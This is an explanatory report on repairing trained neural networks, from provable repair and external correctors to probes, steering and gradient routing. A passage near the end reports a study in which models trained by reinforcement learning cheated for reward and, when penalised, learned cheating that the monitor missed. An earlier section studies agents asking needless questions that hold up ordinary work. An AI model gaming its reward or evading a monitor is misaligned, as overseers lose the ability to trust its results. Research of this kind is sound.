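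Routing errors can be as destructive as damaged weights. Chhetri and colleagues also tested A-GRACE, which adds a small trained network to GRACE so that related problems match the same key. After successive edits, it did well on CodeQwen, scoring 0.95 on unrelated problems, but it scored 0.00 on the other two models. The original weights were unchanged, so the stored corrections must have been replacing states for unrelated problems.

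The simplest store holds text. In *Learning to repair*, Tandon, Madaan and colleagues (2022) paired a fixed model that wrote step-by-step plans, such as how to bake a cake, with a growing memory of users' feedback. For each new request, the system looked up feedback on similar past cases, and a second model used it to correct the plan. This improved error repair by up to 30 points, but improved the avoidance of similar mistakes on new inputs by at most 7 points. Language models have since become much better at using text in their prompts, which helps explain why an external store did so well in Ren and colleagues' experiments.

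Stored edits need little space. For Llama 3, a GRACE entry consists of two lists of 4,096 numbers, so 10,000 entries take up about 1% as much space as the model. The added time is a bigger drawback. In Liu and colleagues' tests, SERAC took 0.81 seconds per prompt on Llama 3, compared with 0.32 for a model with edited weights.

A store also makes a bad correction easy to undo, because the engineer can delete the entry. Subtracting an old update from edited weights is less reliable, because the program calculated every later update with the old one in place. The engineer could therefore keep new corrections in a store, so users benefit at once, and write them into the weights in large batches after testing.

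## Repairing small networks with a mathematical proof

After most kinds of repair, engineers have to test the model to find out whether the fix worked. In provable repair, an engineer writes down a condition, for example that the score for 7 must be higher than the score for any other digit, and specifies where it must hold, either on a list of inputs or on every input in a continuous region. An algorithm then changes the network so that the condition is guaranteed to hold for those inputs, though not necessarily for others.

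A proof that covers a whole region of inputs can catch failures that tests on individual inputs miss. In *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) built a network with two inputs and disabled some of its neurons to remove a skill. The skill seemed to be gone when they tested the network on a grid of 40,401 inputs and on 300 random ones, but a solver found that it survived in a band 0.0006 wide between the grid points. They had designed this network so that these tests would miss the skill. Ordinary training also produced three such cases in networks with four or five inputs, though the skill survived on less than two millionths of the possible inputs.

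Uddin and colleagues proved that choosing better test inputs would not solve the problem. If a fixed procedure only runs the network on finitely many inputs, and it approves at least one network from which the skill has really been removed, then it also approves some network in which the skill survives. This is a precise version of Boiten's objection to testing. Such a small pocket of surviving skill hardly matters to ordinary users, but it could matter if an attacker is looking for it.

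### Networks made of flat pieces

Most proofs about regions work only for ReLU networks. Each neuron in such a network adds up its weighted inputs. If the total is positive, the neuron is on and outputs that total; otherwise it is off and outputs zero. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network's output is a linear function of its input. The graph of the output is therefore made of flat pieces that meet where a neuron switches. The set of inputs under each piece is called a linear region.

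A single neuron with a weight of 1 and a constant of −1 outputs *x* − 1 when *x* is above 1, and 0 otherwise. At *x* = 3 it outputs 2. Suppose an engineer needs it to output at least 3 there. She could raise the weight to 4/3, since 4/3 × 3 − 1 = 3. But the neuron would then switch on at 0.75 instead of 1, so an input of 0.9 would give 0.2 instead of 0.

A weight sets both the slope of a linear piece of the network's function and the position of that piece's edge. In a large network, changing one weight can move many edges, and whenever an edge passes an input, the formula for that input's output changes. This makes an exact search for good weights impractical even in quite small networks.

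In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) kept two copies of the network's weights. The first copy, the activation channel, determines which neurons are on. The second, the value channel, computes the output using those neurons. The copies start out identical, so the network behaves as it did before. The algorithm then changes one layer of the value channel, which leaves the boundaries between the network's linear regions in place.

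In the example, the first copy keeps the neuron on exactly when *x* is above 1. If the engineer adds *u* to the weight and *v* to the constant in the second copy, the output at *x* = 3 becomes 2 + 3*u* + *v*. She needs

2 + 3*u* + *v* ≥ 3.

The smallest change, measured by |*u*| + |*v*|, is *u* = 1/3 and *v* = 0, because the weight has three times as much effect as the constant. The output at 0.9 is still 0.

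For a given input, the network's output is linear in the changes to one layer of the second copy, no matter how deep the network is. Each faulty input therefore adds a few inequalities like the one above, and linear programming finds the smallest change that satisfies them all. If there is no solution, the solver proves that none exists. For example, no values of *u* and *v* can give an output of 1 at *x* = 0.5, because the first copy keeps the neuron off there.

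The engineer can also set a condition for a region, such as an output of at least 1.5 for every *x* from 2 to 4. The output over this range is a straight line, so she only has to check the two ends:

1 + 2*u* + *v* ≥ 1.5 and 3 + 4*u* + *v* ≥ 1.5.

Setting *u* to 0.25 satisfies both conditions and so covers infinitely many inputs. If a region crosses an edge, the algorithm divides it there and checks the corners of each part.

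For a list of separate inputs, anyone can confirm the repair by running the network on them. The proof also shows that the repair is the smallest possible change to the chosen layer, or that no change to that layer would work. For a whole region of inputs, the proof shows that the repair holds for every input in the region, which nobody could check one by one.

### Photographs, foggy digits and aircraft

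Sotoudeh and Thakur tried this on three networks. The first was SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights, which they cut down to nine classes. It correctly classified 93.6% of ordinary photos but only 18.6% of a set of 752 unusually difficult ones. They repaired it on all 752.

The second network classified handwritten digits. It got 96.5% of clean images right and 19.5% of images with added fog. Here each condition covered a line from a clean image to its foggy version. Every point on the line is an image with a different amount of fog, and the repaired network had to give them all the same label. The table shows results for 100 lines.

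The third was one of the ACAS Xu networks, which advise pilots how to turn to avoid another aircraft. It has 13,350 weights, takes five numbers that describe the situation, and chooses one of five advisories. Earlier researchers had shown that it breaks a safety rule in some situations.

| Task and method | Condition on the repair set | Similar unseen inputs right, before and after | Right answers lost elsewhere |
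|---|---|---|---|
| Photos, provable repair | Met | Not measured | 5.3 points |
| Photos, fine-tuning, better settings | Met | Not measured | 13.4 points |
| Foggy digits, provable repair, layer 2 | Met on whole lines | 19.5%, 62.4% | 2.4 points |
| Foggy digits, provable repair, layer 3 | Met on whole lines | 19.5%, 65.5% | 5.9 points |
| Foggy digits, fine-tuning, better settings | Met at sampled points | 19.5%, 79.5% | 3.2 points |
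| Foggy digits, fine-tuning, worse settings | Met at sampled points | 19.5%, 57.2% | 31.4 points |
| Aircraft, provable repair | Met on whole slices | 0%, 94.7% | 0 of 5,466 |
| Aircraft, fine-tuning | 181 sampled points wrong, up from 3 | 0%, 96.0% | 650 of 5,466 |

The figure for photos is slightly optimistic, because it comes from the layer where repair lost the fewest right answers on the test photos. With all 752 photos, the algorithm succeeded on seven of ten layers, ran out of time on one, and proved that no repair existed in the other two. For the aircraft network, it succeeded only on the last layer.

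Although provable repair met the condition, fine-tuning with good settings generalised better. It corrected 14 to 17 percentage points more of the unseen foggy digits and lost few right answers. But small changes in the settings could ruin the network, and one run got stuck near the accuracy of guessing. Provable repair has no such settings to choose. It also did better with less data. With 10 lines instead of 100, it gained 30.7 points on unseen foggy digits and lost 1.3 elsewhere, while the better fine-tuning run gained 27.5 and lost 8.3.

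The proof for the aircraft network covers only ten flat slices of the five-dimensional space of situations. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired slices because the algorithm that finds linear regions can handle only two dimensions at a time in a network of this size. The slices have no volume in five dimensions, so almost every real situation lies outside them. There, the evidence is an ordinary test, in which 290 of 5,466 known violations remained. The safety rule also allows either of two advisories, but a linear program can't express "or", so they required whichever of the two the network already scored higher at each corner.

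### A patch for one region

The single neuron shows two drawbacks of the method. After the first repair, the output jumps from 0 to 1/3 as *x* passes 1. The repair also raises the output at 10 from 9 to 12.3, although the engineer only wanted to correct the output at 3, so even the smallest change to the weights can change the outputs a lot.

*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) presents REASSURE, a method that repairs a network without changing its original weights. It finds the linear region that contains the faulty input and adds a small patch network whose output is zero almost everywhere else.

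In their example, a network with two neurons outputs

ReLU(*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ − 1) + ReLU(2*x*₁ − *x*₂),

where ReLU(*z*) is *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the output must stay between 0 and 2. At (0.9, 0.9) it is 2.6. Where both neurons are on, the output simplifies to 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1, which ranges from 0 to 3, so subtracting a third of it brings it within the limits. The largest reduction is 1, at the corner (1, 1), and no correction can manage with less, because the output there has to fall from 3 to 2. (The paper gives a different correction, −½*x*₁ − ½*x*₂. This looks like a slip, since it takes the output at (0.3, 0.4) from 0.3 to −0.05.)

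To confine a correction *p* to its region, REASSURE uses a support network *g*, which outputs 1 inside the region and falls steeply to 0 just outside. The patch is

ReLU(*p* + *Kg* − *K*) − ReLU(−*p* + *Kg* − *K*),

where *K* is at least as large as *p* ever gets in either direction. Inside the region, *Kg* − *K* is zero and the patch equals *p*. Where *g* is 0, both terms are zero and the patch does nothing.

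Fu and Li prove that this always produces a network that meets the condition. If *g* falls steeply enough, they also prove the following:

- Linear regions that don't touch the patched one keep exactly the same outputs.
- Neighbouring regions that already met the condition still meet it, so a new patch can't undo an old one.
- No other repair that is linear on the region has a smaller maximum change in output.

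This guarantee is much stronger than anything available for ROME or AlphaEdit. But in the narrow strip next to the patched region, where *g* is falling, the proof ensures only the written condition, so outputs there can change in ways the condition doesn't cover.

The patches are so well confined that they hardly generalise. Fu and Li patched errors that a digit classifier had made on a set of 10,000 test images. Its accuracy on those images rose from 98.0% to 98.1% after 10 patches, 98.5% after 50 and 99.0% after 100. The patched images account for the whole rise, to within rounding, so on balance the patches corrected no other errors. Each image has 784 pixels, and a linear region in that many dimensions probably contains hardly any realistic images besides the patched one. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method did worse on the same task, lowering accuracy to 96.1% after 100 repairs.

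REASSURE is more useful when there are few inputs and an engineer can list all the faulty regions. Fu and Li tested it on a simplified aircraft network with three inputs, which must advise "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. The network broke this rule in 87 linear regions. REASSURE repaired all 87, and accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 97.8%. It broke none of the 79 regions where the network correctly advised "strong left" for an intruder on the right. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method also repaired all 87, but accuracy fell to 85.6% when it changed the first layer and 70.5% when it changed the last. But each REASSURE patch added 66 weights on average, so the 87 patches added about 5,700 weights to a network that began with about 3,000.

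Repairing a network to meet a condition can also make it worse at its main task. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) reports that REASSURE significantly reduced performance inside the repaired regions. The paper's own method guarantees the condition only for the samples it repairs. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs neither a second copy of the weights nor a patch.

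### Correctors outside the network

Alexander Gorban, Ivan Tyukin and their colleagues also leave the original system unchanged, but their method does not require linear regions. Their corrector combines a simple classifier that recognises situations like a known error with a new rule for what to output in those situations. Like the external memories for language models, it causes no regressions as long as it recognises only the right cases. Their theorems explain why a simple classifier can often do this.

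Suppose a system describes each case with *n* numbers, making each case a point in *n* dimensions, and the points are spread evenly through a ball. The corrector draws a line from the centre of the ball through the error, places a plane at right angles to it about 71% of the way to the surface, and treats every case beyond the plane as an error. In two dimensions this would work poorly, because about 9% of all cases would lie beyond the boundary. But random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so other points barely extend in the error's direction. In 100 dimensions, the chance that a random correct case lies beyond the plane is at most 1 in 2⁵¹.

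*Stochastic Separation Theorems* (Gorban and Tyukin, 2017) proves bounds of this kind. Its formula gives a 99% probability that a plane in 100 dimensions separates one random error from about 22 trillion correct cases. It gives the same probability that every one of 2.7 million random points can be separated from all the others.

Real data aren't spread evenly through a ball. In *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants*, Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues (2018) replaced the assumption of an even spread with a weaker one, that the data have no sharp peaks, meaning that no region whose volume is exponentially small in *n* has a high probability. This holds, for example, if the density is never more than *C* ÷ *r*ⁿ times that of an even spread, where *C* and *r* don't depend on *n*. They warn that the dimension that matters can be much lower than the number of measurements. A picture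 may have thousands of pixels but vary in only a few dozen important ways.

They also show that the correct cases can lie anywhere in the ball as long as the error falls at random, but real errors often don't. For example, the criminal's prize email lay close to a friend's genuine one.

The assumption also limits generalisation. If every point can be separated from all the others, the plane that isolates one error also separates it from other errors, including unseen ones of the same kind. A corrector can generalise only if related errors lie close together, but the assumption limits how tightly points can cluster. Gorban and colleagues recommend grouping errors into clusters before correcting them, but the theorem for single errors does not predict how many related errors a corrector will catch, so this has to be measured.

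*One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems* (2016) reports that, in practice, correctors with a single neuron fixed more than ten independent mistakes without damaging existing skills. Gorban and colleagues describe similar results for a network that detects pedestrians in video.

*Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees* (Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumptions about dimension and the shape of the data. Its corrector only accepts or rejects a classifier's answer. The paper proves an upper limit on the share of wrong answers the corrector accepts. This limit depends on how strict the corrector is and how many known errors the engineer used to build it.

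Tyukin and colleagues tested the corrector on a classifier that identifies five forms of Roman pottery from photos of fragments. For two of the forms, it let through 58% and 73% of the wrong answers, above the limits of 39% and 46%. They attributed this to the small sample, since the test contained only 12 and 15 wrong answers for those forms. But they had also used the same data to choose the corrector's direction and to set its threshold, which the theorem doesn't permit, so the guarantee didn't strictly apply.

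The corrector also made the system answer much less often. The original classifier labelled roughly 370 of the 887 test fragments correctly. With the corrector, the system gave only 157 answers, of which 108 were correct. The share of its answers that were correct rose from 42% to 69%, but it withheld about seven in ten of the correct answers it used to give.

### Larger networks and language models

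Provable methods have reached larger networks mainly by changing only a small part near the output. Fu and Li repaired a version of AlexNet with about 60 million weights by patching only its last few layers. After 50 repairs, accuracy had fallen from 83.1% to 81.3%, whereas Sotoudeh and Thakur's method left it at 68.9%. However, Fu and Li's patches were confined to a region of the network's internal signals rather than a region of images. In *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, Nawas, Tao and Thakur guarantee that a repaired transformer, the type of network that language models also use, classifies a chosen set of images correctly.

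*WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repaired BERT, an early language model with about 110 million weights, and a smaller version called DistilBERT. BERT seems to be among the largest networks repaired with a guarantee so far, but the method changes only one layer, with about 590,000 weights. Both models sorted text into two classes. The tasks were to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The errors came from texts altered slightly to fool the models.

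WARP changes the layer just before the last one, so the output isn't linear in the weights being changed. It uses the gradient approximation from earlier in this report, solves for a small change, recalculates, and repeats until the actual network classifies every listed text correctly. It also protects a list of texts that the model already classified correctly. WARP fixed all the listed errors and preserved all the protected answers, but results differed for texts on neither list.

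| Model and task | Right answers lost, protected texts | Right answers lost, other texts | Unseen altered texts right, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, reviews | 0 of 800 | 8.6% | 22.3%, 69.0% |
| BERT, reviews | 0 of 800 | 7.3% | 23.2%, 64.7% |
| DistilBERT, sentence pairs | 0 of 200 | 16.2% | 37.4%, 44.1% |
| BERT, sentence pairs | 0 of 200 | 13.8% | 39.3%, 47.9% |

The guarantee held for every text it covered, but the repaired model lost 7% to 16% of its right answers on other texts. Without a protected list, accuracy on other texts fell to nearly zero. On reviews, WARP generalised better to unseen altered texts than LoRA applied to the same layer, which got 57% to 60% of them right. But LoRA lost only 2% to 3% of the other right answers. On sentence pairs, both repaired models still did worse than guessing on unseen altered texts.

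*Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (2026) identifies large families of weight changes to more modern language models, such as flipping signs or setting weights to zero, that provably leave every prediction on a declared list unchanged. An engineer would still have to find a change in one of these families that fixes an error.

Proofs over regions are harder to extend to language models, partly because these models aren't made of flat pieces. They use operations that an exact solver can't handle, such as softmax, which turns scores into proportions. For a small transformer, Uddin and colleagues instead calculated limits on how far each signal could move. These limits are safe but can be too loose to prove something that is true. In a separate small model without softmax, they covered every possible sequence of tokens, which would be infeasible for a chatbot that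 accepts thousands of tokens at a time.

A language model's answer is a sequence of words rather than one of two classes. Hsu and colleagues note that applying their method to models that generate text may require a new definition of the margin by which the right answer outscores the others.

Even a perfect solver would need a precisely stated condition to prove. The rule "Advise strong right when the intruder is near and on the left" translates directly into inequalities, but Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that harmful abilities in real models may have no definition that a computer can check. Edits to facts, such as Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, have the same problem.

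## Correcting an agent that asks needless questions

An error in an agent's behaviour can be as hard to define as an error of fact. If a user says "ship the draft addressed to Sam", the agent should ship it if there is only one such draft and ask which one if there are two. Nobody can write a condition that separates clear requests from unclear ones for every task, so Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied the problem in a small artificial setting where a simple rule is enough.

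The agent sees a one-line request and a workspace of three items, and it replies with either an action on one item or a question. The scenarios come in pairs with identically worded requests. In one scenario the items make the request clear, and in the other they make it ambiguous. An agent that just asked fewer questions would improve on the clear scenarios and get worse on the ambiguous ones, so the pairs reveal regressions as well as corrections.

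An automatic overseer stands in for a human supervisor. It has the right answer for every scenario, so it can flag each needless question and supply the action the agent should have taken. Two people, one of them an author, judged samples of the same episodes, and their judgments almost always matched the overseer's.

The method works only on models that sometimes ask needlessly and sometimes act, because it relies on comparing the two cases. Of the 13 model families the researchers tried, five qualified. Three of the others asked about every clear request, two almost never asked even when they should have, and three broke the reply format too often. Four of the five that qualified asked questions in response to about 84% to 90% of clear requests, and the fifth, Phi-4, did so for about 36%. The findings don't cover models that always ask, although those need correcting most.

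### Finding the decision inside the model

Zavattari and colleagues first trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal state as input, to predict whether the model was about to ask a needless question. They recorded the state in each layer at the last token before the reply and used the overseer's interventions as labels. The probe was almost always right in the later layers, but this proves little, because for Qwen a classifier given only the wording and layout of the prompt did nearly as well.

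The second step tests for causation. The probe's weights define a direction, and the researchers changed how far the state extends along it, leaving everything else unchanged. In a toy example with two numbers instead of thousands, the direction might be (0.6, 0.8). A state of (2, 1) has an inner product of 2 with this direction. Suppose 2 is typical before a needless question and −1 is typical before an action. The mild change subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8) from the state, giving (0.2, −1.4), which has an inner product of −1 with the direction. The strong change subtracts twice as much, which lowers the inner product to −4.

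They chose the layer using only training episodes, then counted how many needless questions in new episodes turned into actions. As a control, they repeated the mild change along random directions.

| Model | Depth of the chosen layer | Needless questions tested | Flipped by the strong change | Flipped by the mild change | Flipped by a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78% | 74 | 97% | 20% | 0% |
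| gemma-2-2b | 81% | 76 | 83% | 12% | 0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 66% | 79 | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 55% | 81 | 95% | 16% | 0% |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 24 | 100% | 75% | 0% |

The contrast in the table between the strong change and the random directions doesn't rule out that any equally large push would flip many decisions. There was no strong random control, and the mild one hardly moved the state, because asking and acting episodes have nearly the same average along a random direction.

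Other evidence makes it unlikely that the procedure merely disrupted the model at random. The effect increased abruptly with depth. On Qwen, the same procedure flipped no questions at layer 20, 23% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 28. The new replies were also sensible, and when the researchers let Qwen write out its answers, it acted on the correct item 95% of the time.

### Detecting ambiguity was not the problem

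To check whether models ask needless questions because they mistake clear requests for ambiguous ones, Zavattari and colleagues trained a second probe to tell the two apart. A negative score means "clear". On clear requests, Qwen's states scored −2.65 on average when it acted and −2.22 when it asked, so they carried the information that the request was clear in both cases. Gemma, OLMo and Nemo showed the same pattern.

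The researchers then changed this score directly. Pushing it further towards "clear" removed at most one of 74 needless questions on Qwen and none of 76 on gemma. Pushing it towards "ambiguous" in episodes where the models had acted produced one question in 25 attempts. The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular, so a change along one hardly affects the other.

Training these four models to detect ambiguity better in order to reduce needless questions would therefore target an ability that already works. The evidence is strongest for Qwen and gemma, the only two models on which the researchers ran the direct test. Even those two may use another copy of the same information that the probe didn't find.

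Phi-4, by contrast, had an average score of −41 when it acted and −12 when it asked, so it asked needless questions when the request looked less clear to begin with. Better detection might be the right fix for Phi-4.

### A prompt and a steering rule

The easiest correction to try is telling the model to stop. Zavattari and colleagues added to Qwen's prompt an instruction not to ask unnecessary questions and ran it on 200 new scenarios, three times with different data. The overseer's interventions rose in every run, from 67 to 80, from 65 to 66 and from 72 to 82. This was one instruction on a small model, so it's weak evidence about prompting in general.

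Steering, which means changing a model's internal state as it runs, worked much better. A gate allowed the change only if one probe indicated that the request was clear and the other that a question was coming. The program then applied the change once, at the token before the reply. In the three runs, failures of all kinds fell from 91 to 24, from 86 to 17 and from 95 to 16.

Steering also made Qwen act without asking on more ambiguous requests, with the count rising from 8 to 11, from 6 to 8 and from 5 to 9. That is roughly one new error for every 25 removed, a far better ratio than in most of the earlier cases. But the new errors are usually worse, because shipping the wrong draft does more harm than making the user answer a pointless question.

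The direction mattered less than the gate. The researchers also made another direction by comparing gemma's states under an order to always ask with its states under an order to never ask. With the same gate, this cruder direction cut the overseer's workload by 89%, compared with 63% for the direction learned from interventions. Without a gate, it would presumably suppress legitimate questions too.

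### Training the correction into the weights

Steering requires running the probes and the gate whenever the model is used. The alternative is to change the weights, which Zavattari and colleagues did with two versions of LoRA. Both trained on the overseer's corrections and on the model's own replies from episodes that needed no correction. One version changed every layer, which is ordinary imitation training. The other changed only a band of layers around the place where the decision had flipped (8 of Qwen's 36).

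To pass, a run had to cut both the overseer's interventions and total workload by at least half. It could lose at most 10 of about 100 legitimate questions and at most 5 points on a test of general ability.

| Model | Training in the located layers | Training in all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Passed 3 of 3 | Failed 3 of 3. Lost 14, 11 and 12 legitimate questions and began repeating questions the user had answered |
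| gemma-2-2b | Failed its only run. Never asked at all | Passed its only run. Gained 11 legitimate questions |
| OLMo-3-7B | Failed 3 of 3. Lost 15, 12 and 12 legitimate questions | Passed 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | Failed 3 of 3. Lost 51, 92 and 81 legitimate questions | Passed 2 of 3. The other run lost 15 and repeated more answered questions |
| Phi-4 | Passed 1 of 3 | Passed 3 of 3 |

Confined training was clearly better only on Qwen, where it cut the overseer's workload by 84% to 86% without lowering general ability. It passed again in two more runs with new random choices, once exactly at the limit. Ordinary imitation did better on three other model families.

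The counts of lost questions are net, so the number of individual regressions may be higher. The overseer also accepts any question about an ambiguous request, however badly worded, and so would miss a decline in the questions' quality.

After confined training, Gemma acted on all 100 clear requests and all 100 ambiguous ones. It would have scored perfectly on a test of only clear requests, the kind that prompted the fix, so a test that narrow would have been misleading.

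With a band of three layers, gemma couldn't learn the corrections. With 8 to 12 layers, it learned never to ask, and with 18 of its 26 layers, it learned to act on clear requests and keep asking about ambiguous ones. This suggests that gemma learned never to ask because learning when to apply the corrected behaviour took more capacity than learning the behaviour itself. Qwen learned both with eight layers, so the width needed depends on the model.

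Phi-4's mixed result is partly due to how the researchers measured workload. Each scenario the overseer watches adds one point, and each intervention adds two more. In the first run, it watched 61 of 200 scenarios and intervened 10 times, for a workload of 81 points, three quarters of it from watching. Confined training reduced Phi-4's failures from 28 to 10, but the workload fell by only 28% because the overseer's trust level recovers slowly, so it kept watching. If the researchers had judged by failures instead, confined training would have passed two of three runs and missed the third by one lost question.

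### Two rules that failed

After the first two model families, Zavattari and colleagues thought they could predict which kind of training to use without trying both. On Qwen, where confined training worked, the direction for asking was nearly perpendicular to the cruder always-or-never direction (cosine 0.12). On gemma, where it failed, the cosine was 0.52. They wrote down the rule that confined training works when the two directions are well separated.

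OLMo had the cleanest separation, at 0.07. The rule predicted that confined training would pass and imitation would fail, but the opposite happened. The researchers then noticed that OLMo's decision sat near the middle of the network, and wrote a second rule, that confined training in the middle layers makes a model ask fewer legitimate questions. Both rules correctly predicted failure on Nemo. They made different predictions for Phi-4, and both were wrong on the first run, because the model kept enough of its legitimate questions but didn't reduce the workload enough. The researchers had agreed in advance on when to stop, and they didn't propose a third rule.

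The researchers recorded the predictions only in their own notes, so readers have to trust that the predictions came before the results, though researchers are unlikely to invent two failures. The result for Phi-4 also depended on chance. Confined training lost 11 legitimate questions in the second run, as the second rule had predicted, but passed in the third, as the first rule had predicted. A rule based on a fixed property of a model can't predict an outcome that changes from run to run.

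### An error outside the weights

The project began with a different error. In 45% to 67% of episodes, three models asked a reasonable question, received an answer, and then asked again. Before looking for the cause in the weights, the researchers checked the program that ran the agent. The program had been leaving the agent's first question out of the text for the second step. When they included it, the error disappeared in both models they retested.

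Training the models to stop asking twice would have hidden this bug and perhaps suppressed second questions that users needed. But the same symptom later did come from the weights, when imitation training made Qwen repeat answered questions in 9 to 15 of 100 episodes, even with the first question in its input. An engineer can't find the cause from the symptom alone, and checking what the model receives takes almost no effort.

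### Confining changes in other models

One possible reason for the failures is that the best place to make a change moves during training. *IRepair* (Imtiaz, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three older language models that often produced toxic text. At each training step, the method measures how sensitive each layer is to a batch of toxic examples, using the size of the gradient. It then trains only the most sensitive layer so that the model produces harmless text, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on ordinary text.

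The table gives an automatic toxicity score from 0 to 100, where lower is better. All four kinds of training include the penalty.

| Model | Before | All layers | Least sensitive layer at each step | One fixed layer, the most sensitive at the start | Most sensitive layer at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 812 million weights | 41.5 | 13.9 | 42.1 | 39.0 | 5.1 |
| GPT-2, 1.6 billion | 48.2 | 5.2 | 47.3 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
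| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | 40.9 | 37.9 | 40.9 | 40.6 | 4.9 |

Locating the problem once worked on only one of the three models, the one whose most sensitive layer stood out most. Locating it again at each step worked on all three. Average perplexity on ordinary text rose from 17.1 to 19.0, compared with 19.8 for training all layers. Part of the advantage may come from larger steps, because the researchers tuned each method separately and the selective one ended up with a learning rate ten times as high. They argue that selectivity makes such large steps safe. They didn't count individual regressions.

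Which layers to train also depends on what an engineer wants to teach. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on five kinds of invented material, changing either all layers or only an early, middle or late quarter. For each kind, they measured whether the model learned the material, applied it to new cases, and avoided using it where it didn't apply. These measures are close to the three requirements for a good fix.

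Training only the early layers worked best for keeping the model from applying a new word's meaning where it didn't belong. The model got 68% of such cases right, compared with 40% when all layers were trained, but it applied the word to new cases much less often. For rules about behaviour, such as when to take a certain action, training the late layers taught the action almost as well as training the whole network. Training the middle layers was 22 percentage points better than training the late layers at teaching the model to withhold the action, in all five models tested. Training all layers was best on all three measures.

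That last result fits the success of ordinary imitation on needless questions. The advantage of middle layers fits less well, since OLMo and Nemo lost their legitimate questions when training was confined to layers near the middle. Ramnauth and Scassellati found that the choice of model explained 34% of the variation between their results, and the kind of material 25%. They warn that their results don't show that networks contain separate modules.

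### Building in separable parts

If trained networks don't have separate parts, engineers could try to create them, for example by dividing a network after training. *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026) describes a series of projects that split a classifier into one module per class, so that an engineer can replace the module for a faulty class without retraining the rest. It reports that the first such modules matched the original network's accuracy. But *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021), from the same series, found some loss of accuracy in all nine of its tests. The approach also suits only errors that belong to a particular class, so it doesn't suit a habit of asking needless questions.

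Gradient routing creates the parts during training instead. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) label some of the training data and let those examples change only a chosen region of the network. Deleting the region afterwards should remove what the network learned from them. The method can work even when many relevant examples have no label. The researchers explain that once the region handles a topic, it also reduces the errors on unlabelled examples, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the topic. They call this absorption.

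When Cloud and colleagues deleted the region of a model that had learned from words about viruses, the model got about as much worse at ordinary text as at virology. A short round of fine-tuning repaired most of the damage to ordinary text, but the model remained worse at virology. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) applied a similar method to memorised passages and found that it weakened the model even before any deletion. The longer the model trained, the more deleting the region harmed its performance on other text.

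Later versions reduced these drawbacks. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) removed biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia, and the model learned everything else 6% more slowly. Restoring the biology took seven times as much fine-tuning as after a standard method for removing knowledge from a finished model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) gave each of several subjects its own small module and tested models of up to 5 billion weights. Switching off a module had nearly the same effect as training a separate model without that subject.

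Removing a subject is easier than correcting a habit, because someone can label the relevant documents before training starts. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a problem closer to that of needless questions. They used reinforcement learning to train models on tasks where they could score well by cheating, with a monitor that caught only some kinds of cheating. Penalising the cheating it caught taught the models to cheat in other ways. Routing the training updates from those cases into added weights, then deleting those weights, removed nearly all the cheating in the main experiment, including kinds the monitor couldn't detect. In some other tests, though, this method left the models worse at the intended task than penalties did, possibly because the deleted weights also held useful skills.

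All these versions of gradient routing require someone to decide, before the relevant training, what might later need to be removed. An unexpected error discovered after release therefore has no region of its own.

### Whether interpretability makes models correctable

Interpretability research tries to explain how a network's weights and internal states produce its outputs. Its supporters hope this will let engineers correct a model much as programmers correct code. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* argues for using interpretability during training. In its example, a model trains on mathematics solutions written in the style of a pirate, so it learns both mathematics and pirate talk. Goodfire wants tools that split each training update into parts with readable labels, so that a developer can keep the mathematics and discard the pirate talk. The developer would need to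 notice the error in an update, but wouldn't need to foresee it before training began.

There is some evidence that parts of this are possible. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small language model into simple pieces, only a few of which matter for any one input. As a proof of concept, they then rewrote by hand a piece involved in predicting words about emotions. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) used a component's weights to work out which words it promotes, then strengthened that component. The expected words became likelier, and words belonging to the other edited components were unaffected in 97% of cases. The test covered only those words, so it doesn't rule out regressions elsewhere.

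The first argument against locating an error before correcting it is that knowing the correct location has helped little. Tracing a fact didn't show where to edit it, and finding the layers behind needless questions led to a reliably better way of training in only one family in five. Boiten's objection that a network's structure doesn't match its functions is too sweeping for a model in which one direction controls whether it asks a question. But a direction that controls a decision in one layer is not a separate part, and changing the weights around it had unpredictable side effects.

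The needless-question study better supports using interpretability to diagnose errors and to decide when to apply a fix. The probes ruled out an obvious but probably useless repair, and the gate prevented steering on most legitimate questions. An engineer could use the probes and the gate without knowing which weights to change.

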